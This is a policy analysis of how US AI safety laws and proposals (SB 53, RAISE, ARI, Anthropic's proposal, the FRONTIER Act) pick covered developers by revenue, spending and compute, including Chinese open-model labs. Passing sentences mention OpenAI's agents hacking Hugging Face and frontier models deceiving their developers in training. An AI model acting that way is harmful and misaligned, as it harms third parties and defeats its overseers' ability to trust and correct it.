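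New York also requires large developers to file an ownership statement, which must include their main place of business and any New York offices. Failing to file can cost a developer $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. A company with no staff in New York has very little reason to comply, though the penalty does give one to companies with staff there. Until the New York and Illinois laws take effect in January, California is the only one of the three states that can enforce its law.

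Public share listings let a California regulator check whether a developer meets the revenue condition without the developer's cooperation. Z.ai publishes its revenue twice a year, and Moonshot will have to do the same if its planned Hong Kong listing goes ahead. The regulator has no similar way to check either company's compute.

### An American developer of open models

Comparing these companies with Nvidia separates the effects of openness from those of nationality. Nvidia is based in Santa Clara, California, and also publishes open models. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on another family of open models, lists Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and GLM-5.2 among that family's open-weight competitors. Nvidia has far more than $500 million in revenue, nearly all of it from hardware, so it meets the revenue condition even though people can download Nemotron for free.

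If Nvidia trained Nemotron with more than 10^26 operations, California would require it to have a safety framework, and the attorney general could collect any fine within the state. Nvidia probably used fewer operations than that. When it announced the model in December 2025, it described Nemotron as having about 500 billion parameters, with up to 50 billion active at a time. At that size, pretraining would need more than 300 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, about ten times what DeepSeek used for V4-Pro.

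Whether a state can punish a developer that breaks the law depends on the developer's nationality. Even where it can, punishment would do no good once the model's weights have been openly released. California could fine Nvidia for publishing a dangerous model without assessing it, but copies of the model would remain in circulation, just as copies of K3 would.

### What Chinese developers publish about safety

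Moonshot's public description of K3 gives results on 45 benchmarks, covering coding, office work, vision and other skills. None of them measures whether the model could help build a biological weapon or escape human control. According to *Kimi K3*, a set of study notes on the release by Diogenes and Oratis, the longer technical report does evaluate K3's hacking abilities. Moonshot published that evaluation voluntarily, and it covers one of the dangers for which California would require a large developer to assess its models.

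The description also unintentionally compares the models' safeguards. One of Moonshot's own coding tests includes cybersecurity tasks, so the company reports how often competing models declined them. Out of 80 tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused ten, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused one and switched to a fallback on 13. Moonshot lists no refusals by K3. Some of those tasks may have been harmless, in which case K3 was more useful. But if K3 completed tasks that two American developers had judged too risky, it lacks important safeguards, and Moonshot does not discuss this.

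The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, asked eight experts to grade eight developers for its AI Safety Index of December 2025. The experts used 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. They gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Z.ai and DeepSeek received a D, as did the American companies Meta and xAI. Alibaba's cloud division received a D−. The experts did not grade Moonshot.

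These grades are a year old and partly measure how much a company publishes in English. Even so, it is hard to blame the problem on China alone, since Meta and xAI did no better than Z.ai. Voluntary commitments have not made much difference. Zhipu (Z.ai) was the only Chinese company among the first sixteen to sign the Seoul summit's safety commitments in May 2024, which included publishing a framework for severe risks. Nineteen months later, the panel gave it a D.

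### Competition with American companies

Some critics think that rules which bind American developers but miss Chinese ones leave the danger in place and help a rival. *Moonshot AI Launches Kimi K3 Model, Rivals US AI* (2026) reports that after K3's launch David Sacks, a technology investor who advises President Trump, called the Chinese gains concerning and blamed regulation for holding American companies back. He favored less regulation at home, which would put the two countries' developers on equal terms but leave the risk unaddressed.

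The state laws cost developers too little to explain much of K3's success. A $5 million safety programme would cost a developer with $10 billion in revenue 0.05% of its sales, while Moonshot competes by charging far less for similar work. Safeguards are a more serious competitive handicap, because a security engineer has a reason to switch to K3 if another model keeps refusing a legitimate request. But SB 53 does not specify which requests a developer must refuse. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own safeguards and might keep them without the law. Claude Fable 5 still beat K3 on Moonshot's test, by 77% to 73%.

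The complaint is stronger for smaller American companies. An American open-weight developer with $600 million in revenue and a model above the compute threshold would have to pay for a framework and, in Illinois, an annual audit, while a Chinese competitor of the same size might safely ignore both requirements. Removing the revenue test would worsen this imbalance because it would cover more American companies without making the rules easier to enforce against foreign ones.

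### Acting through hosts, buyers and chip suppliers

Others conclude that no measure of a developer's size will make a law enforceable against a company beyond the state's reach, so they look for companies within reach to regulate. The best candidates are those that host the models. K3 fits on a hard drive, but running it well takes data-centre hardware, and most American businesses would rather pay a host such as Together AI or Microsoft than buy their own. These hosts are within reach because they have American staff, contracts and bank accounts. The state laws give them no duties when they offer K3, because they did not train it. A legislature could require hosts to test any sufficiently capable model before selling access to it, or to watch for customers using it in cyberattacks.

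Hosts already do some of the necessary work. DigitalOcean checked its version of K3 against Moonshot's benchmarks before launch, and Moonshot is discussing with the large cloud companies how to audit the number of tokens sold. A company that can count a customer's tokens to pay royalties can also keep records for an investigation. But a determined attacker can rent chips and run a private copy, or use a host in another country, so host rules would do more to stop careless or opportunistic misuse than a foreign intelligence service. The rules would also become less effective as developers distil large models into ones that run on a desktop computer.

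Governments can refuse to buy or use a model. New York barred DeepSeek from state devices in February 2025, which protects the state's own data but leaves everyone else free to use DeepSeek. A wider ban is more contentious. K3 started a debate in Silicon Valley over whether the United States should prohibit Chinese open models, according to *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans on Chinese open source* (Feng, 2026). In July, 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and IBM, signed an open letter urging Congress not to restrict open models too early. Nvidia and Microsoft have a commercial interest in the outcome, since Nvidia sells chips to companies that host such models and Microsoft was soon negotiating to host K3. A ban would still hurt businesses that have built products on these models, and it would not remove existing copies.

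The federal government can also restrict the supply of chips, which no state can do. A White House official accused Moonshot of building K3 with banned Nvidia chips and by distilling American models, though Nvidia's chief executive disagreed (Stan (2026), in *White House*). A compute shortage forced Moonshot to stop accepting new subscribers soon after K3's launch. But because K3's weights are public, American hosts with plenty of chips can serve the customers Moonshot turns away. Chip controls may therefore reduce Moonshot's revenue more than they reduce the use of K3. They have not stopped Z.ai either, which has moved more of its work to Chinese chips since Washington put it on an export blacklist in January 2025.

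Only an agreement with Beijing could impose a safety test before a Chinese laboratory publishes its model weights. China already requires companies to register public chatbots and assess their security. Much of that assessment concerns political content, but the officials who oversee it could add tests for weapons or hacking capabilities. American states cannot negotiate such an agreement, and the federal government's accusations over K3 have probably made one harder to reach.

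Defenders can prepare for attacks without anyone else's cooperation. They can run the same open models privately on confidential data, without asking a foreign company for access. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, one of Z.ai's open models helped repair the vulnerabilities, according to Caixin.

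## Proposals that count spending instead of revenue

A laboratory pays for chips and researchers long before it has customers, so a spending test could cover a company like SSI years before a revenue test would. New York's legislature passed a spending test in June 2025, but the state replaced it with California's revenue test before it took effect. Dean Ball, a policy writer, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor, sketched a different one in July 2025. In August 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington advocacy group, proposed another for a federal law. The New York and ARI versions also require a training run of about 10^26 operations or more. For lean developers, that requirement matters more than the dollar amount.

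### A billion dollars a year on research

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, suggests covering any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The research must involve advanced models trained on large and varied data, and its stated or foreseeable aim must be to give them broad abilities comparable to human thinking. The proposal has no compute condition, so the hypothetical laboratory Alder would qualify on its spending alone.

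Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to apply to companies because much of what can go wrong doesn't come from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish the internal body that guards against such failures. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, for example if one is a highly capable agent and the other is much weaker but contains the knowledge needed to make a biological threat. American law already regulates many banks and insurers as companies, partly because their products change quickly. A lapse in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky, whereas a drug usually stays as safe as it was when it left the factory.

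They also think a test based on individual models goes out of date too fast. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model trained with reinforcement learning that outperformed many larger ones at mathematics and coding. Its training almost certainly used too little compute to meet a 10^26 threshold. It is also unclear what a compute test should count, such as the compute that generated a model's training data, or the part of a run that engineers had to repeat after a crash. A company-wide spending total avoids most of these questions because it includes the money whichever model it was spent on.

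The paper argues that a high spending threshold would spare start-ups and focus regulators' limited time on the five to ten American firms at the frontier. It also argues that legislators would have to revise the threshold less often, because those firms' budgets should change more slowly than their models. The paper doesn't compare spending with revenue, and most of these arguments would support a high revenue threshold equally well. A better reason to prefer spending follows from the paper's account of the risks. A company's research budget, unlike its sales, is a rough measure of how much risky work it does, because training, testing and guarding models are all part of research.

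Ball and Ramakrishnan call their wording illustrative and say legislators could choose another amount, count only compute, or combine spending with a compute threshold. They give no calculation for the $1 billion figure, so it is better read as an example than as an estimate of the spending level at which the danger begins.

The planned-spending clause would probably have covered Anthropic from January 2024, two years before the company would have met California's revenue condition. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and about $2.4 billion in 2024. Even if serving customers had cost twice its 2024 revenue, more than $1.6 billion of that year's spending would have been left for research. The clause would probably still have missed Anthropic in 2023, the year it launched Claude.

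SSI has raised enough to spend $1 billion a year for several years, but nobody outside the company knows whether it does. With about fifty employees, it would have to spend most of that on computing. A developer that spends little would stay exempt until its total research budget reached the threshold. Z.ai, a Chinese company, spent about $630 million a year on research, based on the first half of 2026, so it would fall below a $1 billion threshold but above a $500 million one.

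### New York's $100 million test

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025) counted a model as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and its compute cost more than $100 million. A developer was a "large developer" if it had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. A developer that trained its own large model automatically met the spending requirement, because one such model already cost more than $100 million. The total was cumulative, so a developer that qualified once would have remained covered after it stopped training.

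*An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, an article from the AI policy news site Transformer, named SSI as a company the test might reach. The duties could have applied to SSI even without customers, because the bill counted a developer's own use of a model as deployment, except for purposes such as training and evaluation. But SSI would have needed one very large training run. A hundred experiments of 10^25 operations each, at perhaps $7 million apiece, would cost $700 million without producing a frontier model.

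The dollar condition also raised the amount of compute a developer could use before the law applied. At Heim and Koessler's mid-2024 estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations, a run would need about 1.4 × 10^26 operations to cost $100 million. If the price halved, the run would need about 2.9 × 10^26. But at the rate DeepSeek reported for V3, 10^26 operations would cost about $160 million, so the dollar condition would exempt no developer above the compute threshold.

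The blogger Zvi, in *RTFB the RAISE Act*, supported the bill and expected its $100 million spending threshold to limit it to a handful of laboratories. A reader replied that the bill would not cover a training run of 10^26 operations that cost $99 million, and that cheaper hardware would make it easier to stay under the threshold. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, California's vetoed SB 1047 gained its own $100 million condition because critics feared that falling prices would bring more developers above a fixed compute threshold. The condition prevents that, but it also lets a later developer train an equally capable model for less than $100 million without being covered.

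Gluck (2025), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, points out that the original RAISE bill placed duties only on large developers, while California's law places some on every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. New York's later switch to the California model added a few duties for some companies. A laboratory that spent $80 million training a model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations would have owed nothing under the original bill, but will owe basic reports from January 2027. But a laboratory with a $200 million training run and no revenue escapes the main duties that the original bill would have imposed.

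### The clause on distilled models

RAISE also counted a distilled model as a frontier model if its own compute cost exceeded $5 million, its abilities were similar or equivalent to its teacher's, and the teacher was a frontier model trained above the compute and cost thresholds. In *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, Lapowsky cites sources who said the clause was meant to make the law cover companies like DeepSeek. When the governor proposed removing it, one of them complained that this "let China off the hook."

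The bill's wording would probably not have covered DeepSeek. A company that only distilled models would still have had to spend more than $100 million in total on frontier models to count as a large developer. DeepSeek's reported $5.6 million for V3 was just above the bill's $5 million mark for distilled models, and V4-Pro would have added about $16 million at the same price per operation. Even if both counted as distilled frontier models, the total would have been less than a quarter of the required amount.

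The teacher model must also have been trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic used fewer to train most of its 2026 Claude models, so a copy of one of those would not have counted, however closely it matched the original.

The clause would have affected the large American laboratories more, since they often distil their biggest models into smaller ones. It would have extended their safety duties to some of those smaller models, even those trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations. Zvi expected most distilled models costing more than $5 million to come from companies that already trained frontier models, based on a forecast from OpenAI's o3-pro model.

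The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the bill that Governor Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, repeals the original article and defines a frontier model only by the kind of model it is and the number of operations used to train it. This removes both the spending test and the clause on distillation. Law firms' summaries differ on whether the distillation clause survived, but Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), an alert published four days after the signing, reports both changes correctly.

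The conflicting accounts came out earlier. On 2 January, before the legislature had passed the amendments, National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) predicted that the distillation clause would remain alongside the new revenue test. The law firm Alston & Bird described the original spending test and distillation clause as the law. The $5 million figure also causes some confusion because an earlier print of the bill put it in the definition of a large developer, and Cooley repeats that version when it describes the original law.

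Toner (2026) told the US Senate in April that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had all reported attempts by Chinese firms to distil their models. New York removed the clause just as Google was reporting the attempts on its models. Keeping the clause would have done little about those firms unless the legislature had also lowered the $100 million threshold for total spending.

### Why New York dropped the spending test

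New York dropped the spending test as part of a larger bargain. In December 2025 Hochul replaced the legislature's text with California's almost word for word, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). The bill's sponsors then won back a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, more detailed safety plans and a new oversight office, but not the spending test. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) lists the test among their main losses and says it would have covered well-funded developers with little revenue, as well as Chinese companies. It is right about the first group, but the compute condition would have excluded DeepSeek and probably Moonshot.

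Hochul's public explanation was that she wanted to match California and have "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" (quoted in National Law Review). Julie Samuels, who runs the industry group Tech:NYC, told the public radio station WRVO (2025) that copying California would create a "de facto national standard", since every major technology company is in both states. Neither argued that revenue is a better sign of danger than spending.

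The money companies save under uniform rules is a weak argument against New York using a spending test when California uses a revenue test. A developer that meets California's revenue test would have had the same status in New York under either test, as long as its training run was expensive enough. The spending test would have created extra work mainly for companies that California exempts, which were the companies it was meant to reach. New York also accepted other differences from California, including a shorter reporting deadline and ownership statements.

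Industry pressure probably contributed to Hochul's rewrite of RAISE. Transformer found that the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 in New York in 2025 and spent over $100,000 on digital advertising against RAISE and other bills. City & State (2025) had earlier reported that technology companies lobbied the state to adopt California's law instead. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in SSI, but there is no public evidence that it objected to the spending test in particular. Lapowsky's sources said the rewrite went further than Tech:NYC had asked. A spokesperson for the governor denied that campaign donations influenced her decisions.

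### ARI's federal blueprint

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes covering any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. The $100 million can include training for any AI model, so a laboratory whose largest run costs $70 million could reach the spending threshold with another $30 million of smaller runs. New York's original bill would have exempted that laboratory.

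A rich laboratory without revenue would therefore be covered early in its first very large training run, if it had already spent $100 million on training over the previous year. Its duties would be much heavier than those California imposes. It would have to publish a safety framework that met federal minimum standards, let government examiners test its models and inspect its safety practices, and report every quarter on how far AI was automating its research. These duties would also apply to models that only its own staff used, which matters for a company like SSI.

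A lean developer would escape coverage as long as its runs stayed below 10^26 operations, however much it spent. ARI acknowledges that better algorithms will weaken the compute threshold, and would require the regulator to review it on a fixed schedule. It wants to eventually move to a definition based on what models can do.

If the regulator lowered the threshold to 10^25 operations, the spending condition would begin to matter for DeepSeek. At the rate of $2 per chip hour that DeepSeek used in its own accounts, $100 million pays for 50 million chip hours, or about 5,700 chips running all year. That is nearly three times the number of chips in the cluster that trained V3. But outside estimates of DeepSeek's hardware are far higher, so DeepSeek would probably qualify if it used enough of those chips for training.

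Counting only the past year's spending can exclude a developer whose model is still widely used. Suppose a company trains a frontier model for $200 million in 2027 and then stops training to concentrate on sales. By 2029 it would no longer meet ARI's spending condition, even if millions of people were using the model. New York's cumulative total avoided this problem, and a federal law could avoid it by keeping a developer covered for as long as anyone could use its model.

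The table applies the three tests to four hypothetical developers with no revenue.

| Developer | Ball and Ramakrishnan | RAISE as first passed | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run of 3 × 10^26 operations for $210 million; $2 billion a year on research | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Many runs, all below 10^26; $2 billion a year on research | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| One run of 1.1 × 10^26 for $77 million; $300 million a year on research, half of it on training | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
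| One run of 10^25 for $16 million; $60 million a year on research | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

California's revenue test would exempt all four developers from its main duties. Every spending test covers the company with a large budget and a large training run, but only Ball and Ramakrishnan's covers a company that spreads the same budget over smaller runs. No spending test covers the lean developer in the last row.

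### How to measure spending on AI

Research spending is harder to measure than revenue because companies mix it with other costs. The same chips may serve customers during the day and train models at night, so a regulator would need a rule for dividing such costs, perhaps by chip hours. A laboratory without customers has few costs to divide, because it spends nearly everything on research. A spending test is therefore easiest to apply to the companies that a revenue test is most likely to miss.

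Staff costs are harder to count. Companies normally include the value of shares they give to researchers in their research costs. If the law did the same, a small laboratory with a very high valuation could report hundreds of millions of dollars in spending without buying any chips. Legislators would also have to decide whether safety research counts. Including it would give a company just below the threshold a small reason to do less of it, but excluding it would tempt companies to relabel other work as safety research.

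Whether a company passes a spending threshold can also depend on when it counts hardware costs. SemiAnalysis estimates that DeepSeek's servers cost about $1.6 billion. A company that spent that much on servers in one year would pass a $1 billion threshold at once if it counted the cash it paid. If it spread the cost over four years, as accountants usually do with equipment, it would count $400 million a year and might never pass. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording refers only to what a company "has spent", which allows either reading.

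New York's bill dealt with ownership more neatly by defining compute cost as what the final training run would cost at average published US cloud prices when training began. A laboratory would have arrived at the same figure whether it rented its chips, owned them or borrowed them from an investor. At $2 per chip-hour, a year's use of 20,000 donated chips is worth $350 million, but the laboratory may have spent almost nothing. ARI's blueprint does not specify how to count such a gift.

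New York's definition covered only the final training run and left out failed runs and experiments, so it was similar to the figure DeepSeek published for V3. The definition also let developers make their own reasonable assessment of the cost. A broader definition would fit the purpose better, and could include all the compute a company used for research, priced at market rates, plus salaries and data.

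Both revenue and spending tests face a lack of public figures, since private companies don't publish their research budgets and most don't publish their revenue. Spending may be easier to check from outside, because large AI developers buy from a few chip makers and cloud companies that keep invoices. A state could require any company that spends more than, say, half the threshold to file a confidential annual statement.

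Of the three proposals, only Ball and Ramakrishnan's counts planned spending. This would remove most of the delay that lets a fast-growing company escape a test based on last year's accounts. A laboratory that raised $5 billion in December and budgeted $2 billion for the next year would be covered in January. But a plan is easier to disguise than a payment, and a company could write a budget of $950 million and then exceed it. It would escape coverage for only one year, because its actual spending would bring it under the law the following January. California already counts intended compute in much the same way.

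A developer might also divide its research among several companies so that none spent $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long experience with such schemes and can sometimes hold owners liable for a sham company's debts, merge the estates of related firms in bankruptcy, or treat linked employers as one business. Ball and Ramakrishnan also think any attempt at evasion would be obvious because so few companies are near the frontier. Their sample wording has no rule on affiliates, but a legislature could copy California's.

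A spending test is harder to avoid through licensing than a revenue test. If the hypothetical laboratory Birch sells its model through another company, Cedar, Birch's revenue falls but its research spending does not. To get below a spending threshold, a company has to do less research or, like DeepSeek, do it more cheaply.

### The reply to the charge of underinclusion

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that rules for the biggest spenders would miss some dangerous models. If dangerous abilities spread widely, they write, models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons, and company-level rules might not be enough. They argue that such rules would still be necessary because the most advanced models may bring new risks, such as sophisticated deception of their developers during training, and may make familiar risks worse. The public and the government would need to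 learn about those risks from the companies that encounter them first.

The two admit that "we do not have any very good answer" for models behind the frontier. They suggest that a separate set of company rules might work if only a manageable number of firms were building the dangerous systems, but they doubt the number would stay manageable for long. Strict limits on who may possess or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation. They are more confident about making critical infrastructure harder to attack, partly by using frontier models for defence.

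Company-level rules can be worth having even if they leave some risks to other laws, so being incomplete is not a good reason to abandon them. A spending test can cover a rich laboratory that sells nothing, such as SSI, so that case doesn't need this defence.

Counting spending is a much weaker answer to the objection about lean developers. In 2025 Ball and Ramakrishnan treated the spread of dangerous abilities as a future possibility, but by April 2026 DeepSeek was only about eight months behind the American frontier on CAISI's tests. Lowering the spending threshold would help only for a while. At the rate of progress that Ho and colleagues estimated, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost less than $3 million in two years, even if chips got no cheaper. A threshold low enough to cover developers at that level would also cover many of the start-ups that Ball and Ramakrishnan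 want to spare.

Their reply also depends on the biggest spenders remaining at the frontier, which they broadly have so far. But if a company such as Flapping Airplanes trained a leading model with little data and compute, the new risks that Ball and Ramakrishnan most want to study could first appear at a developer below their threshold. In a footnote, they mention covering any developer whose model clearly shows highly dangerous abilities. They advise caution because experts still disagree about how to recognise such abilities, and because developers would have a reason not to look for abilities that would bring them under the rules.

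## Combining revenue with spending: Anthropic's proposal and the FRONTIER Act

Two American proposals from the summer of 2026 use both revenue and spending to decide which AI developers to cover. Anthropic's, published in June, covers a developer that meets either threshold. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, reserves its main duties for developers that meet both. AI laboratories usually spend heavily before they have much to sell, so Anthropic's proposal can cover a developer on spending alone, before the developer has enough revenue for the FRONTIER Act's main duties to apply.

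### Anthropic's "or"

A year earlier, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) had suggested both measures, with example cutoffs of about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. The wording leaves unclear whether meeting either cutoff should bring a developer under the law, or whether legislators could choose between them. California's legislators used the $100 million figure in an early version of SB 53, raised it to $500 million before passing the bill, and never adopted a spending figure. If they had covered developers that met either a revenue or a spending cutoff, a laboratory with no sales would have owed the main duties once it was spending $1 billion a year and had passed the compute threshold.

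Anthropic (2026), which is clearer than the earlier version, recommends covering a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. This rule is "C and (R or S)", with the compute threshold C set at a tenth of the states' figure.

Anthropic would be covered by its own proposal. It took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and Kaplan's statement that most of that year's Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations implies that some took more. The lower compute threshold would also bring in many Claude models that the state laws don't cover. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the proposal, since it already publishes much of what the framework would require and its rivals would have to catch up. But the financial tests would exempt its smaller rivals,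 which suggests that Anthropic isn't trying to burden them.

The revenue half counts only income from AI. This resolves Chilson's complaint that a bank could become a large developer because of its lending revenue, and it would probably exclude the advertising sales that put xAI over California's threshold. However, the framework doesn't specify whether to add affiliates' revenue, and it doesn't define "AI-derived", so a regulator would have to decide whether Nvidia's chip sales count. These questions matter less because a company can qualify on either revenue or research spending, and one as large as Nvidia would qualify on spending anyway.

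Among the lean Chinese developers, the rule would probably cover Moonshot, based on its 2026 revenue, and might cover DeepSeek. An American regulator would still have trouble enforcing it against either company.

The framework is narrower than California's law in one respect, because all its duties apply only to covered developers. Those duties include having a safety framework, publishing a risk report every six months, using an outside evaluator and running a security programme. A laboratory that spent $900 million a year, sold nothing and trained a model with 10^27 FLOP would have none of these duties. California's law would at least require it to report serious incidents.

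### The June discussion draft

Obernolte and Trahan first used California's revenue threshold. Their discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, released on 4 June 2026, would have required a safety framework and outside audits only from developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*.

The draft also set a minimum revenue for the lower class of duties, which no state had done. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a company needed more than $50 million in gross revenue to count as a frontier developer. If SSI had trained a model with 10^27 operations and someone had stolen the weights, the draft would not have required it to report the theft to the federal government. The draft would also have suspended state laws on model development for three years, so SSI would probably have been exempt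 from California's basic duties too.

Much of the early opposition concerned other issues. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours of its release. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) identifies the critics as the House Democratic Commission on AI, which found the draft inadequate. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

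The revenue test had at least one persistent critic. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an online commentary on the July bill, had called the gap in the draft the "Ilya loophole", after SSI's Ilya Sutskever, because a laboratory with plenty of capital and no revenue could train frontier models and have no duties.

### What the July bill changed

The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported that the FRONTIER Act turns one part of the draft into legislative text. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, all of which require a developer to have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or started such a training run. The dollar amounts cover the previous 36 months and include affiliates.

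| Tier | Revenue | AI development spending | Main duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Report with each released model; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety framework; yearly compliance audit; registration; regular summaries of in-house risks |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside verifier |

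Because the sums cover three years, a company with steady finances counts as large at about $17 million in revenue and $333 million in development spending a year. Anthropic's $1 billion spending threshold applies to a single year, so it is three times as high.

The bill settles some of the measurement problems with a spending test. It counts amounts "paid or incurred" for developing, training, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, regardless of how the company accounts for them. A laboratory that buys $1.6 billion of servers for training meets the spending condition immediately, even if its accounts spread the cost over four years. Safety testing counts, but the cost of running models for customers is not on the list. Donated chips might still not count, because the laboratory has paid nothing for them.

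The affiliate clause is less carefully drafted. California counts companies that control a developer directly or through intermediaries, but the federal bill mentions only control "through an intermediary". Read literally, the bill would leave out a parent company that owned a laboratory directly. A court might well reject that reading as absurd, but a small correction would remove the doubt.

### Why the sponsors changed the test

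The July *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Trahan describes the upper tiers as "keyed to AI-related development expenditures" but doesn't explain why the sponsors dropped the draft's $500 million test. The sponsors' public statements are about size in general. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte says the bill focuses on the largest developers and most advanced models, and his co-sponsor Scott Franklin says not every developer should face the same regulation. Both remarks are equally consistent with a revenue test.

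The sponsors probably changed the bill because they accepted the criticism of the draft. They removed the revenue floor from the lowest tier, where the gap was worst, and made spending a condition for the upper two. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* credits the bill with fixing the problem. The timing is consistent with the sponsors having responded to the criticism, but nothing they have published confirms that they did.

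Their reason for keeping a revenue condition in the upper tiers is less clear, but an argument from investors may help explain it. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz argues in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds* that tests based on compute or training cost are unlikely to protect start-ups from rules meant for big platforms, and that a revenue test might do better. A $50 million revenue floor keeps a little of that protection.

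However, the floor protects very few ordinary start-ups, because the spending condition has already excluded them. It can exempt frontier developers from the large tier only if they have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years. For a company spending $333 million a year, a $5 million safety programme would add 1.5% to its spending. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in SSI, one of the few companies that might benefit from the floor.

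### A laboratory with no sales

Suppose a laboratory called Hazel has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, spends $2 billion a year on AI research and has never sold anything. Anthropic's proposal covers Hazel because its annual spending is twice the proposal's threshold, which makes its lack of revenue irrelevant. Over 36 months, Hazel has spent $6 billion, six times the FRONTIER Act's spending threshold for a large developer, but it stays in the Act's lowest tier because it has no revenue.

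If Hazel had earned $60 million over those three years, it would have been a large developer. It would then have needed a safety framework and a yearly audit, and would have had to summarise the risks of using its models in-house. The extra sales equal 1% of its spending and are almost no indication of how dangerous its model is.

The table compares Hazel with three other hypothetical developers whose yearly figures stay the same for three years. All their revenue comes from AI.

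| Developer | Large in California? | Covered by Anthropic's proposal? | Large under the FRONTIER Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazel: 3 × 10^26 operations, $2 billion a year spent, no revenue | No | Yes | No |
| Hazel with $60 million in sales over three years | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 × 10^26 operations, $400 million a year spent, $20 million a year earned | No | No | Yes |
| 3 × 10^26 operations, $250 million a year spent, $600 million a year earned | Yes | Yes | No |
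| 5 × 10^25 operations, $2 billion a year spent, $2 billion a year earned | No | Yes | No |

Coverage depends on the amounts as well as on whether a company must meet both the spending and revenue thresholds or only one. The FRONTIER Act requires both, but it still covers the company that spends $400 million a year, because it counts three years together, which comes to $1.2 billion of spending and $60 million of revenue. Anthropic's proposal misses this company even though meeting one threshold would be enough, because neither its yearly spending nor its yearly revenue is high enough.

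The lean company with $600 million in sales would instead go from covered to uncovered, a loss for the public. California already requires a safety framework from it. The FRONTIER Act would displace that requirement without imposing its own, because the company spends only $750 million in three years.

SSI's position under the bill may depend on whether its bank interest counts as revenue, because the bill doesn't define gross revenues. SSI could earn about $320 million a year in interest on its investors' money, which is below California's threshold but would pass the federal $50 million floor in about two months. If interest doesn't count, SSI could spend billions of dollars more and remain exempt from the framework until it had a product. The same uncertainty would affect any well-funded lab without sales, but a one-sentence definition of gross revenues could resolve it.

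A similar gap exists at the top, where the revenue floor is a hundred times higher. A laboratory that had spent $15 billion in three years and earned $4 billion would count as a large developer but not a very large one. It would have to hire an auditor to check whether it followed its own framework, but would not need a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework was good enough. *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, a favourable account from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, calls the verifier system the bill's core feature. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* estimates that roughly five companies are in the top tier.

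Anthropic's accounts show roughly how big a company must be to reach the top tier. From 2023 to 2025, Anthropic had about $5 billion in revenue and spent about $10.2 billion on compute and infrastructure, so on 1 January 2026 it would have been almost exactly at both thresholds. Some of that infrastructure served customers, and its cost doesn't count toward the spending threshold, but researchers' salaries would have made up some of the difference.

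### A window that moves every month

The FRONTIER Act applies its financial test on the first day of every month, using each developer's finances over the previous 36 months. This removes most of the delay in the state laws, which use the previous calendar year. Birch, the hypothetical laboratory that starts selling in February 2027 and takes in $2 billion by December, would not count as large in California until 1 January 2028. If the federal bill were already fully in force and Birch had spent $1 billion on development, Birch would count as large on 1 March 2027. It would then have 90 days, until 30 May, to publish its framework.

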